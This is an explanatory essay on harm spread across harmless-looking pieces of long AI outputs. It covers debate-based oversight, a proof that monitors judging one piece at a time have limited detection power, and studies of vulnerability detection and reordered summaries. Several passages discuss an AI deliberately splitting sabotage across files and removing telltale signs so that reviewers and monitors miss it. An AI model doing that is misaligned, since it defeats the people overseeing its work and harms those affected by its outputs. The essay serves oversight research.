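# Harm spread across harmless-looking pieces of a long AI output, and how a debate can expose it

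## Harm spread across pieces, and how a debate judges a long output

An AI system can produce an output that nobody has time to read in full, such as a code change across hundreds of files, a long report, or a record of thousands of actions on a computer. People usually check such an output one part at a time. This kind of check misses *locally benign* harm, where each part looks harmless to the checker and only the combination does damage. One proposal for supervising long outputs is debate, in which two AI systems argue about the output before a judge who could not check it alone. Debate has the same problem when the judge rules on one excerpt at a time. Three possible remedies are to have a debater explain how the parts combine, have someone trace data from part to part, or have the judge work from summaries of the whole.

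Suppose a hospital asks an AI to write software that calculates drug doses for children, and the AI delivers 200 files. Each file is a *piece*, a part of the output small enough to judge by itself. One file stores a child's weight exactly as the nurse types it, and the nurses at this hospital enter weights in pounds. Another file multiplies the stored weight by 10, because the drug's dose is 10 mg per kilogram. A third blocks any dose above 1,000 mg.

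A nurse enters 44 for a child who weighs 44 pounds, which is 20 kg. The child should get 20 × 10 = 200 mg. The program computes 44 × 10 = 440 mg, and since 440 is below 1,000, the dose goes through.

No file is wrong when read alone. Forms ordinarily store what people type into them. Multiplying a weight by 10 is correct for a weight in kilograms. A ceiling of 1,000 mg is also sensible, since that is the right dose for a patient of 100 kg, but when the weight is in pounds, the ceiling does not limit the dose until a child weighs more than 100 pounds (about 45 kg). It is also unclear which file to blame, because a programmer could fix the error by converting pounds to kilograms in either the weight form or the dose formula. If two programmers each made one of these repairs without telling the other, the program would convert the weight twice and give the child about 91 mg.

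### Three ways to spread harm

In the dose program the pieces *work together*: each contributes something different, and the harm comes from the fit between them. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built 600 tasks of this kind for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one of them a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client, Mei Lin. The session's page gives the temperature of the hot tub, 40 °C. Mei's client record, on another page, notes that she is 22 weeks pregnant and has advice to avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page carries a warning, and "nobody is hiding it", as Zhou and colleagues put it. They state the condition formally. With $I$ for the instruction and $o_1, \ldots, o_n$ for the screens that the agent meets, every task must satisfy

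$$\text{harm}(I) = \text{false}, \qquad \text{harm}(o_i) = \text{false for every } i, \qquad \text{harm}(I, o_1, \ldots, o_n) = \text{true}.$$

Individual pages look innocent to people. Human annotators who saw the pages one at a time flagged 2 of 144 pages that appear only in the harmful versions of the tasks, and 3 of 144 that appear only in the harmless versions.

*Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026), a study of how AI systems moderate video, uses a looser condition, in which each component is harmless on its own but some combination of two or more is harmful. This condition fits the dose program better, because two files produce the overdose, a third fails to stop it, and the other 197 are not involved.

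Harm can also *add up* from small amounts. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a user who asks an AI to click a button on a website (*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a 2025 post from the AI company Anthropic). The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertising systems with masses of fake clicks. Suppose the AI's record holds 50,000 such clicks. The clicks don't interact, and deleting one leaves the fraud in place, whereas fixing one file in the dose program removes the overdose. A checker has to count the clicks, because no single click shows how many there are.

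A text made of true parts can still mislead through their order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, compare two versions of a story about Amy and Mike. In the true version, Mike's violence comes before the break-up and before Amy goes out with John. In the other, the outing comes first, so it seems to have provoked the violence and Amy seems partly to blame. To make many such texts, they had a language model split plot summaries into events, shuffled the events, and had the model rewrite each story in the new order, one event at a time. Human raters checked 200 of the rewritten stories. At every level of shuffling, they found the events intact in at least 98 per cent of the texts and the meaning changed in at least 96 per cent.

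An AI that writes up the testing of the dose program could mislead the hospital in the same way. "Staff tested the calculator" and "staff replaced the weight form" can both be true, but a reader who doesn't know which happened first can't tell whether anybody tested the form now in use.

### Accident or sabotage

We can't tell from the dose files why they don't fit together. The AI may have lost track of a unit across 200 files, or it may have worked out that no reviewer compares the weight form with the dose formula and left the mismatch there on purpose. The program could be identical in either case. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish these cases by what the AI knows. They call it a *mistake* when the AI causes harm without realising it, and *misalignment* when it knowingly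 causes harm against its developer's intent. They leave mistakes outside the paper's scope because they think standard engineering practice, such as testing, greatly reduces the risk when there is no adversary.

That division is of little use to a judge of outputs, though it makes sense for a developer deciding where to put research effort. The judge has the files but not the AI's reasons, and the child gets 440 mg whether the mismatch is accidental or deliberate, so the judge has to catch both kinds. Sabotage is harder to catch because an AI that means harm can choose a mismatch that the hospital's tests don't cover. An accidental mismatch isn't placed to avoid the tests, and a single test with a real child's weight would probably expose this one.

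The 2024 XZ Utils case shows how patiently an adversary can spread an attack, though as far as anyone knows, people, not an AI, were behind it. XZ Utils is a free data-compression package widely used on Linux computers. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, someone using the name Jia Tan won the trust of the project's only maintainer, became a maintainer too, and used the position to add a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's machines. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) dates the attacker's activity from 29 October 2021 to 28 March 2024. Much of it, including translations and routine upkeep, appeared to benefit the project. The backdoor itself had several parts, according to *How the XZ backdoor works* (Alden, 2024).

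Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, was running routine speed tests when he noticed logins using far too much processor time. TechSpot's *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor found in widely used utility* reports a delay of 600 milliseconds. He traced the slowdown to the backdoor and announced it on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. LWN's account of the discovery mentions "a massive bit of luck". The case is not a pure example of locally benign harm, since the attacker also concealed some plainly hostile code. But Freund found the backdoor by noticing a problem in the running system, after two years of reviewing contributions one by one had failed to expose it.

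### How a debate works

Shah and colleagues argue that supervising an AI gets harder as its abilities outgrow the overseer's, so AI systems will have to do part of the overseeing. The overseer then needs a reason to believe the AI that helps. To provide one, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems be set against each other. Both see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose whatever the other gets wrong.

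For the hospital, the question would be whether the program is safe to use. The *accuser* is the debater who says it is harmful, and the *defender* is the one who says it is not. The judge might be a pharmacist who cannot program. Judging every debate would take too much human time, so Irving and colleagues would also train a model to predict the human's verdicts and let it judge most of the debates. This model can be weaker than the debaters, provided that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Their rules do not assign sides, so both debaters may give the same answer, and both should say the program is safe if it is.

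The rules also allow for an answer too long for the judge to read, such as a 100-page report. The debaters have the whole answer and reveal small parts of it in their statements. A part shown to the judge is an *excerpt*. A debater can choose excerpts to mislead the judge but cannot forge them, and Irving and colleagues treat that as a condition for debate to work.

A toy version of debate used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the full image, committed to different digits, and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from six pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters, one honest and one lying, chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images.

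The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call central and regard as an empirical matter. In their example, two debaters recommend a holiday destination. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow the most contested line of argument to its end, leaving other comparisons aside, and a debater who abandons that line loses. The full case for a destination is a tree of points and counterpoints too large to present, and a debate covers one path through it. If both debaters are strong, the outcome on that path is evidence about the whole tree.

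### When exposing one flaw is enough

A debater therefore does not have to answer everything. It is sufficient to show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has given. This rule is what allows a short exchange to settle a question with an enormous number of parts, and counting prime numbers shows how. Write $\pi(x)$ for the number of primes up to $x$. Alice claims a value for $\pi(x)$, and has to give a value for $\pi(x/2)$ as well. Since

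$$\pi(x) = \pi(x/2) + (\text{number of primes between } x/2 \text{ and } x),$$

a false total forces her to be wrong about at least one of the halves. Bob says which. Alice must split that half in turn, Bob picks again, and the disputed range shrinks until it holds a single number. For a range of a million numbers this takes about 20 steps. The judge adds, subtracts, and at the end checks whether one number is prime.

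The method depends on the fact that when a total is wrong, some part of it is wrong too, so each time the debate narrows, a smaller part still contains the error. Similarly, a flawed proof has a first bad step. Irving and colleagues imagine an accuser who begins by naming that step, a lemma on page 1729 of a proof the judge could never follow. Having named the *first* flaw, the accuser cannot go on to reject one statement after another. It also follows that if every part is right, the whole is right. An amateur can therefore referee a game of Go between masters by checking separately that each move obeys the rules and that the final count is correct.

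Locally benign harm lacks the property by definition. The dose program is dangerous even though none of its files is dangerous by itself. Suppose the accuser narrows the debate to the dose formula and shows the judge the line that multiplies by 10. The defender answers, correctly, that the dose is 10 mg per kilogram and the line is right. The accuser moves to the weight form, and the defender answers, also correctly, that a form should store what the nurse types. A judge who rules on each excerpt by itself has nothing to object to. The defender's opening answer, that the program is safe, was false, but defending it required no false statements about any file, so the defender avoided most of whatever difficulty lying poses in this game.

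The error is hard for the accuser to show partly because it is an omission. The AI never wrote the line converting pounds to kilograms, so no excerpt can include it. Debaters in the digit experiment had a similar problem on a smaller scale. They could uncover only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and Irving and colleagues suspect that this restriction was the reason. Their judge at least saw all six pixels together, which is more than a judge sees when ruling on one excerpt at a time.

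The one-flaw rule is also hard to apply to the click farm because the case against it adds up many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues themselves call the rule subtle for such arguments. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if someone has overstated it. An accuser could then say that each click is very slight evidence of fraud, and the defender could not fault that. The judge would still have to add up the evidence, and Irving and colleagues concede that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

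These difficulties arise when a debate considers the pieces separately, and they do not show that debate must fail on such outputs. Irving and colleagues saw that many judgements draw on several lines of evidence at once, while a debate follows only one. They proposed that one debater summarize how the evidence fits together and the other challenge any part of the summary. They said this works perfectly when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but they did not know whether it works in general. It would work on the dose program, because the defender would have to state the unit in which the stored weight reaches the dose formula. Kilograms would contradict the weight form, and pounds would contradict the formula.

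## Why judging excerpts one at a time cannot find it

A hospital that doubts its pharmacist's verdict on the dose program could appoint a better judge, such as an engineer who writes medical software. But her skill may not help much if she also sees only one file at a time. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) studied monitors, which are programs that check each of an AI system's messages or actions separately. They proved that how well any such monitor can detect harm is limited by how much the pieces of a harmful output differ from ordinary pieces. The proof doesn't rely on anything specific to monitors, so it also applies to a judge who rules on excerpts.

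### What makes harm locally benign

Write $x_1, \ldots, x_K$ for the pieces of an output and $C(x_1, \ldots, x_K)$ for the whole that they form together. The *view*, $v$, turns a piece into whatever the judge gets to look at. A harm test, $h$, returns 1 for something harmful and 0 for something harmless. In Hu and Wang's definition, harm is locally benign for the view $v$ if

$$h(v(x_i)) = 0 \text{ for every } i = 1, \ldots, K, \qquad \text{and} \qquad h(C(x_1, \ldots, x_K)) = 1.$$

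The dose program has $K = 200$ files. Let $x_1$ be the weight form, $x_2$ the dose formula and $x_3$ the file with the 1,000 mg ceiling. The view $v(x_2)$ contains only the text of the dose formula, and $h$ returns 0 for it because 10 mg per kilogram is the right dose. It also returns 0 for each of the other 199 files. But $h$ returns 1 for $C$, the complete program with nurses typing in weights in pounds.

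The test $h$ gives the correct answer about what it examines, though a judge may answer differently. Even a judge who agrees with $h$ on all 200 files, and so judges each one correctly, can still approve the program.

Whether harm is locally benign can depend on the view. If the judge saw each file together with a sample of its input data, she would read "44 pounds" beside the dose formula, and $h$ would return 1 for that view, even though the program was unchanged. A narrower view can hide the error. If one file both read the weight in pounds and multiplied it by 10, a judge could catch the error by reading the whole file, but not by reading one line at a time. Zhou and colleagues set the same kind of condition for their computer tasks, with one screen as the view.

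### The limit on a judge of single pieces

A harmless piece can still be evidence that the whole output is harmful. For example, programs with unit errors might contain the comment "check units" slightly more often than sound programs do, so a judge could treat the comment as a warning sign. How well she could detect harmful outputs this way depends on how much their pieces differ, as she sees them, from the pieces of ordinary outputs.

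The same excerpt can appear in both a safe output and a harmful one. A file containing a dose formula that expects kilograms is correct if the program's weight form converts pounds to kilograms, but the same file can be part of a dangerous program if the form doesn't. A judge who sees only that file can't tell which program it came from. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests AI judges that review what AI agents have done. It includes 200 pairs of records, one sound and one faulty, in which the fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the reply gave both records the same verdict in 199 of the pairs, even though it was instructed to check every step. The one exception came from randomness in running the model.

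In other cases the pieces differ a little, and *total variation distance* measures by how much. Let $P_{\text{ord}}(o)$ be the probability that the judge sees $o$ when the piece comes from an ordinary output, and $P_{\text{harm}}(o)$ the probability when it comes from a harmful one. The distance is half the sum of the differences:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_o \left| P_{\text{harm}}(o) - P_{\text{ord}}(o) \right|.$$

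The distance is 0 if the two kinds of piece look exactly alike to the judge, and 1 if no piece of one kind could look the same to the judge as a piece of the other. Suppose weight forms differ only in whether they contain the comment "check units", which appears in 7 per cent of the forms in harmful programs and 5 per cent of those in sound ones. Then the distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02$.

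Hu and Wang's bound concerns two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of pieces from harmful outputs that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of pieces from ordinary outputs that she flags. For a judge who sees one piece,

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \text{TV}.$$

The proof is short. Let $\varphi(o)$ be the probability that the judge flags a piece when she sees $o$. It is 1 if she always flags it, 0 if she never does, and something in between if she tosses a coin. Her true-positive rate is the sum of $\varphi(o)P_{\text{harm}}(o)$ over everything she might see, and her false-positive rate is the sum of $\varphi(o)P_{\text{ord}}(o)$. Subtracting gives

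$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \sum_o \varphi(o)\left[P_{\text{harm}}(o) - P_{\text{ord}}(o)\right].$$

The terms for sights more common in ordinary outputs are negative, so dropping them can only make the sum larger. In the remaining terms, $\varphi(o)$ is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 cannot make the sum smaller. The sum is then the total amount by which some sights are more common in harmful outputs. Since each set of probabilities adds up to 1, other sights must be less common in harmful outputs by the same total. Each total is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the total variation distance.

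If the distance is 0.02 and the judge flags 5 per cent of ordinary pieces, she flags at most 7 per cent of the pieces from harmful outputs. In the example she reaches this ceiling by flagging every form with the comment and no others, but she can't always reach it. If the comment appeared in 42 per cent of the forms from harmful programs and 40 per cent of those from sound ones, the distance would still be 0.02. To keep her false alarms at 5 per cent, though, she could flag only one in eight of the forms with the comment, so she would catch 5.25 per cent of the forms from harmful programs.

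The proof holds however the judge chooses $\varphi$. Training may bring her closer to the ceiling, but only changing what she sees can raise it. Writers on AI-generated content have used this standard statistical result in several forms. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on detecting AI-written text, puts the lowest possible average error at $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})$ when both sources are equally likely. At a distance of 0.02 that is 49 per cent, against 50 for a coin toss. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) cites Le Cam's lemma, under which the false-alarm and miss rates must add up to at least $1 - \text{TV}$. The judge above has 5 per cent false alarms and 93 per cent misses, which add up to 98 per cent, the minimum at that distance.

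She would also learn little from her flags. If one weight form in 100 comes from a harmful program, a flag raises the chance that a form comes from such a program from 1 per cent to only 1.4 per cent. This follows from Bayes' theorem, which Schnell applies to detectors of AI text.

The proof does not establish how small the distance is for real weight forms. Schnell regards distributions of this kind as thought experiments that nobody could hope to estimate exactly. Hu and Wang used a score called AUROC as an indirect guide to the distance. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random piece from a harmful output as more suspicious than a random ordinary piece, so guessing scores 0.5. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives the maximum AUROC as $\tfrac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the distance, and proves that a judge can reach it in some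 cases. For a distance of 0.02, the maximum is about 0.52. A high score therefore proves that the pieces differ, but a score near 0.5 may only mean that the judge is bad at telling them apart.

### Splitting the harm does not by itself hide it

The number of pieces does not appear in the bound for a single piece. Hu and Wang conclude that splitting harm across many pieces does not by itself defeat a judge, because the pieces may keep telltale signs, but the judge fails when those signs are gone.

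Suppose the dose formula's input were named "weight in pounds" and the formula multiplied it by 10 mg per kilogram. The program would still have 200 files and give the same overdose, but a competent judge who opened that one file would object at once. If the input were named "weight", the file would contain no contradiction. The comment "check units" is a weaker sign, and without it the judge would have even less evidence.

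Some signs are hard to remove. In Zhou and colleagues' tasks, the page that describes an item says nothing about the person it could harm. Yet two language models that had to answer either "proceed" or "stop" stopped at this page 11 to 26 percentage points more often in the harmful version of a task than in the harmless one. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to items that are risky for somebody, whoever the recipient is, such as a coin-cell battery. By Hu and Wang's bound, a difference of 11 points in the stopping rate means that the pages in the two versions were at least about 0.11 apart, ignoring sampling error. When one of these models could also answer "unclear", the difference was about zero, even though the sign was still on the page.

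A judge can therefore score well in a test by noticing leftover signs and then fail on outputs that lack them. An AI that plans sabotage and expects a review has a reason to remove those signs.

### Checking every piece, or a sample

A judge who tries to make up for weak evidence by checking all 200 files, and objecting to the program if any file looks suspicious, will raise many false alarms. If she flags 5 per cent of ordinary files, and her errors on different files are independent, a sound program has a probability of $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.0035 per cent, of passing without a flag, so she would reject practically every program. To reject only 5 per cent of sound programs, she could flag no more than about 0.026 per cent of ordinary files.

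Hu and Wang also give an upper bound on the chance that this procedure catches a harmful program: the sum of the false-positive rates for its files plus the sum of their distances. Suppose the three relevant files each have a distance of 0.02 and the other 197 look exactly like ordinary files. With the stricter threshold, the judge catches a harmful program at most about 11 per cent of the time ($0.051 + 0.06$).

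This bound is useful only if few of the pieces carry signs. If all 200 files had a distance of 0.02, the distances would add up to 4, and a limit of 400 per cent rules nothing out. Many faint signs can together be strong evidence. If a judge sees $n$ independent pieces together, each with distance $\delta$, the argument in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives a distance between the two collections of at least $1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. For the click farm's 50,000 clicks and a $\delta$ of 0.02, this is above 0.999. If the clicks were independent, a judge who kept a tally could in principle recognise the fraud almost perfectly, but she would then be judging the record as a whole. For 200 files with the same $\delta$, the formula guarantees nothing, and only three of the dose program's files matter.

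The hospital may not have time for all 200 files anyway. Suppose the judge reads 20, chosen at random. If a single file were bad, she would have it in front of her 10 per cent of the time. The chance that her sample contains all three files involved in the overdose is much smaller:

$$\frac{20}{200} \times \frac{19}{199} \times \frac{18}{198} \approx 0.00087,$$

or about 0.087 per cent, roughly once in 1,150 attempts. The weight form and the dose formula are enough to reveal the mismatch, but even those two turn up together less than 1 per cent of the time. To have an even chance of drawing all three files, she would need to read 159 of the 200.

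Reading everything would not settle the matter either, because she would still have to work out which files to compare. There are

$$\frac{200 \times 199 \times 198}{6} = 1{,}313{,}400$$

ways to choose three files out of 200. At a minute per file, she could read the program in under three and a half hours. At a minute per triple, the comparisons would take about two and a half years without a break.

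In a debate, the accuser can spare the judge this search by picking out the right three files. But if the judge then rules on each file separately, the bound still applies to each ruling.

### Judging the pieces together

The bound is low because the distance between single pieces is small. If the judge sees the weight form and the dose formula side by side, the same proof holds, but the bound now depends on the distance between pairs of files. That distance can be large even when each file looks ordinary.

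The dose program shows how. Either file could convert pounds to kilograms, which gives four versions of the program.

| Weight form | Dose formula | Dose for a child of 44 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| stores pounds | multiplies by 10 | 440 mg |
| converts to kilograms | multiplies by 10 | 200 mg |
| stores pounds | converts, then multiplies by 10 | 200 mg |
| converts to kilograms | converts again, then multiplies by 10 | 91 mg |

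The dose is right when exactly one file converts. Suppose all four versions are equally common. Then the weight form stores pounds in half of the sound programs and half of the harmful ones, so a judge who sees only the form learns nothing about whether the program is harmful. The same is true of the formula. The distance is therefore 0 for each file, but it is 1 for the pair, so a judge who sees both files can always judge correctly.

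This is a small case of *parity*, the question of whether a number is odd or even. Suppose each of $K$ pieces holds one bit, a 0 or a 1, and the output is harmful if the number of ones is even. In the dose program, a 1 stands for a conversion. If every combination of bits is equally common, a judge who has seen all but one of them, say 199 of 200, has learned nothing about whether the output is harmful, because the last bit is as likely to make the count odd as even.

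Real programs are rarely as extreme as the parity example, where even 199 of the 200 bits are useless. Programmers may usually convert a weight as soon as someone enters it, in which case a form that stores pounds would be a mild warning by itself. A judge could also spot the mismatch from one pair of files, without the ceiling file. Parity shows only how badly a judge of single pieces can do when judging the whole is easy.

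### Why seeing every piece may not be enough

Schnell points out that seeing more can never make the best possible judge worse, though it may not make her better. An actual judge can have all the evidence and still fail to use it. In Hu and Wang's experiments, detection fell to chance on single pieces and recovered only when the view showed the assembled object. A view of all the pieces did not always show it.

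The pharmacist example shows why the two views can differ. All 200 files together contain the overdose, but she can't read code. If she is told that the program prescribes 440 mg for a child who weighs 44 pounds, she will see the problem immediately, because that sentence is in a form she can judge, even though it contains far less information than the files.

A judge who can read every piece must also combine them. Zhou and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all the pages of a task and asked whether carrying it out would put anyone at risk. When the model reasoned before answering, it answered "stop" 88 to 92 percentage points more often for harmful tasks than for their harmless counterparts. Without reasoning, the difference shrank to 23 to 30 points, mainly because the model also answered "stop" for about two-thirds of the harmless tasks. The model received the same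 pages in both cases, so the extra errors came from how it used them.

The judge's instructions also matter. In *trajectory-judge*, a judge that saw every step and had to check each one distinguished all the faulty records with unchanged replies from the sound ones. Another judge also saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the final reply gave a reason to. It separated faulty from sound records with a score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Similarly, an engineer who had the whole dose program but was asked only whether each file did its own job might approve all 200 files.

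Finally, the output may not contain the fact that makes it harmful. If no file names the unit for the weights that nurses type, the same 200 files would be safe in a hospital that weighs children in kilograms but cause overdoses in one that uses pounds. A judge who read every line would see identical text in both hospitals, so the distance would be 0 for the whole output, just as it can be for a single file. To find the overdose, she would have to learn from a nurse or from patient records that 44 means 44 pounds.

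## Experiments on judging code, text and debates from pieces

### Security flaws in single functions

Ordinary programs also contain errors that no single part reveals, and researchers who train AI models to find errors have often overlooked this. Many of these models look for *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker could use to crash a program or take it over. Researchers usually test a model by giving it one *function*, a block of code that does one job, and asking whether it contains a vulnerability. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on such models from leading conferences and journals and found that 88 per cent used this kind of test.

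They suspected that the question often has no answer. One of their examples is a function that divides by a number supplied by its *caller*, the code that uses the function. The program can crash if that number can be zero, but the function is harmless if every caller rules out zero beforehand. Nobody can tell which is the case from the function alone.

To find out how common this is, they took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three widely used datasets. Two security researchers independently reviewed every function, along with the change that had fixed the flaw and any public report about it, which took more than 150 hours. The datasets label every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, but such fixes also tidy up code and adjust functions that were not at fault, so the reviewers first checked whether each function had caused a flaw. Only 151 of the 300 had. The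 reviewers judged that none of these 151 flaws could be identified from the function alone. In most cases, the flaw depended on what another function does or on what values a caller passes in.

Risse and colleagues then took 90 functions labelled secure and, for each, tried to invent a surrounding program in which it would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82.

The figure of 82 is weak evidence about real programs, since a function can be easy to misuse even if nobody ever misuses it. The figure of 151 is more informative, though it partly reflects a labelling rule. When programmers could have fixed a flaw in either a function or its caller, the reviewers blamed the function. Under this rule, the faulty file would be the dose formula, not the weight form. If the caller could have prevented a flaw, nobody can confirm the flaw without seeing the caller, so the rule favours flaws that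 need outside context. But blaming the caller instead would not remove the need for context, because a reviewer would then have to see the function being called.

A single function therefore often has no correct verdict on its own, so a better judge would not help. For example, no judge can tell whether the dose formula is safe without knowing which unit the weight is in.

Models nevertheless score well on these datasets. To see how, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the number of times each word occurs in a function, not the order of the words. They measured its success by the F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions it finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifier scored 0.86 on the BigVul dataset, against 0.96 for the best published model, and 0.62 against 0.68 on Devign. It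 did badly only on DiverseVul, where it scored 0.11 against 0.48.

Word counts can't show whether a caller rules out zero, so the classifier must have relied on leftover signs of the kind that Hu and Wang warn about. Risse and colleagues did not prove that the best models do the same. But only 39 of the 100 BigVul functions they reviewed deserved the label "vulnerable". A model that agrees almost perfectly with such labels reproduces many of their mistakes, so its score can't measure how well it finds vulnerabilities.

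These datasets collect flaws that programmers later fixed, presumably almost all of them accidental. They show that a judge that reads one function at a time can miss a flaw even when nobody has tried to hide it, but not how well a saboteur could hide one.

### Asking for conditions instead of a verdict

A judge who sees only one function can still give a useful answer if she is allowed to state the conditions under which the function is safe. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) present a tool that prompts a language model to list what the programmer seems to have assumed, judge whether each assumption is reasonable, and state when it would fail. For the dose formula, a good answer would be that the programmer assumed a weight in kilograms and that the dose will be wrong if another file supplies pounds.

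Liu and Böhme tried the tool on functions behind 50 recent vulnerabilities. For 39 of the vulnerabilities, at least one of the tool's explanations matched the known flaw. The tool produced about 300 findings in total, or 7.9 for every flaw it explained. Some of the findings that didn't match a known flaw may also describe real problems, so the ratio probably overstates the wasted effort.

At the same rate of about six findings per function, the dose program would yield about 1,200 conditions even if each of its 200 files held only one function. Somebody would have to check each condition against the rest of the program. The list would include the answer about kilograms, but the judge still couldn't rule on the program until she knew what the weight form stores.

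### Adding the surrounding code

The obvious remedy is to show the judge the surrounding code too. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on vulnerabilities that depend on several functions. In one of its examples, a function in a Linux driver releases a lock on a record that its caller passes to it. The function looks correct, but after certain errors the caller passes no record, and the system crashes.

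Li and colleagues collected each function's callers, the functions it calls, and the shared variables it uses. They trained two older code models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, first on the functions alone and then on the functions with this extra code attached. Half the functions in each of their three datasets were vulnerable, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The extra code made both models less accurate on every dataset, by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points.

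They improved the results in two further steps. First, they had a language model, GPT-4.1, write a short security profile of each piece of surrounding code and rate its relevance, and they kept only the most relevant pieces. Then they trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Dataset | UniXcoder, function alone | UniXcoder, all surrounding code added | Qwen2.5-Coder, selected code and written reasoning |
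|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 56.65 | 54.22 | 67.78 |
| TitanVul | 63.68 | 62.87 | 73.76 |
| CleanVul | 58.24 | 55.22 | 64.94 |

The reasoning contributed more than the selection. Without training in reasoning, the Qwen model was right only about 52 per cent of the time on each dataset, even when given the selected code. With that training but without the selection, it scored only 1.6 to 2.4 points lower than with both. Reasoning made a similar difference in Zhou and colleagues' computer tasks.

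Extra code doesn't necessarily harm every judge. The older models could take in only 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), including the function itself, so much of the surrounding code may not have fitted. No comparison includes a Qwen model trained to reason about the function alone, so we can't tell how much of the better method's improvement comes from seeing other functions and how much from using a larger model that reasons.

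The surrounding code seems to have helped with some kinds of flaw. On PrimeVul, accuracy on access-control errors, such as a missing permission check, rose from 52 to 79 per cent. Li and colleagues think this is because programs often spread such checks over several functions. But on TitanVul, accuracy fell from 69 to 62 per cent for *double free* errors, in which a program releases the same memory twice. To find these, a judge has to follow the order of events along many paths through the program. Both results come from small groups, of 48 and 29 functions.

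### True events in a misleading order

As with code, every piece of a false summary can pass inspection. The reordered stories of Zheng, Lapata and Pan, such as the one about Amy and Mike, come from a test called MontageLie. Its 1,303 source texts are transcripts of television series or passages from books, and average about 4,200 words. Each comes with a true summary and with false ones that tell the same events in a different order. A judge receives a source and a summary and scores how well the summary agrees with the source.

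Zheng and colleagues made four false versions of each summary by shuffling its events to different degrees. They measured the shuffling by the share of event pairs in the wrong order, which is 80 to 90 per cent in the versions easiest to detect and 5 to 15 per cent in the hardest.

They report results as AUC-ROC, another name for AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100, where random guessing scores 50. A tie between a true summary and a false one counts as half a correct ranking, so a judge who gives every summary the top score also scores 50.

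FactScore, a method that splits a summary into single facts and checks each against the source, scored 50.45. This is expected because every fact in the false versions is true, so the method rates both true and false summaries highly. Methods that check whole sentences did slightly better, and the best scored 56.63.

Zheng and colleagues also asked language models to judge each summary as a whole. GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 64.23. FactScore used the same model in this experiment, so the difference of almost 14 points between the two scores comes from how the model was asked to judge. But the whole-text score is still low. It fell to 58.57 on the versions with the least shuffling, and some smaller models did no better than chance even with the whole text.

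To improve on this, they designed a method called DoveScore, which checks both the facts and their order. A language model first separates events, such as "staff tested the calculator", from descriptions that have no place in time, such as "the calculator has 200 files". It checks both kinds against the source. It then arranges the correct events once in the order of the source and once in the order of the summary, and compares the two. If there are $n$ correct events, the score for order is

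$$S_{EO} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The final score is

$$\alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D,$$

where $S_E$ is the share of events that are correct, $S_D$ is the share of descriptions that are correct, and $\alpha$ is the share of all the facts that are events.

DoveScore reached 65.25, over 8 points better than any other method that splits up the text, but only 1 point better than asking the same model to judge the whole summary. It was slightly worse than the whole-text judge on the least shuffled versions.

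The formula suggests one reason small changes are hard to catch. Suppose a report on testing the dose program lists ten events, all true. In reality, staff tested the calculator and then replaced the weight form. The report puts the replacement first, so the hospital believes that staff tested the new form. If the two events are next to each other, only one of the 45 pairs is in the wrong order, and the report scores $44/45$, or about 0.98. Swapping two neighbouring events that don't matter would lower the score by the same amount.

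MontageLie also provides only limited evidence about deliberate deception. Zheng and colleagues shuffled the events at random, whereas an AI trying to mislead the hospital would make only the one swap that mattered. The judges also had the true account to compare with, but a hospital that receives a test report may have no other record of what happened.

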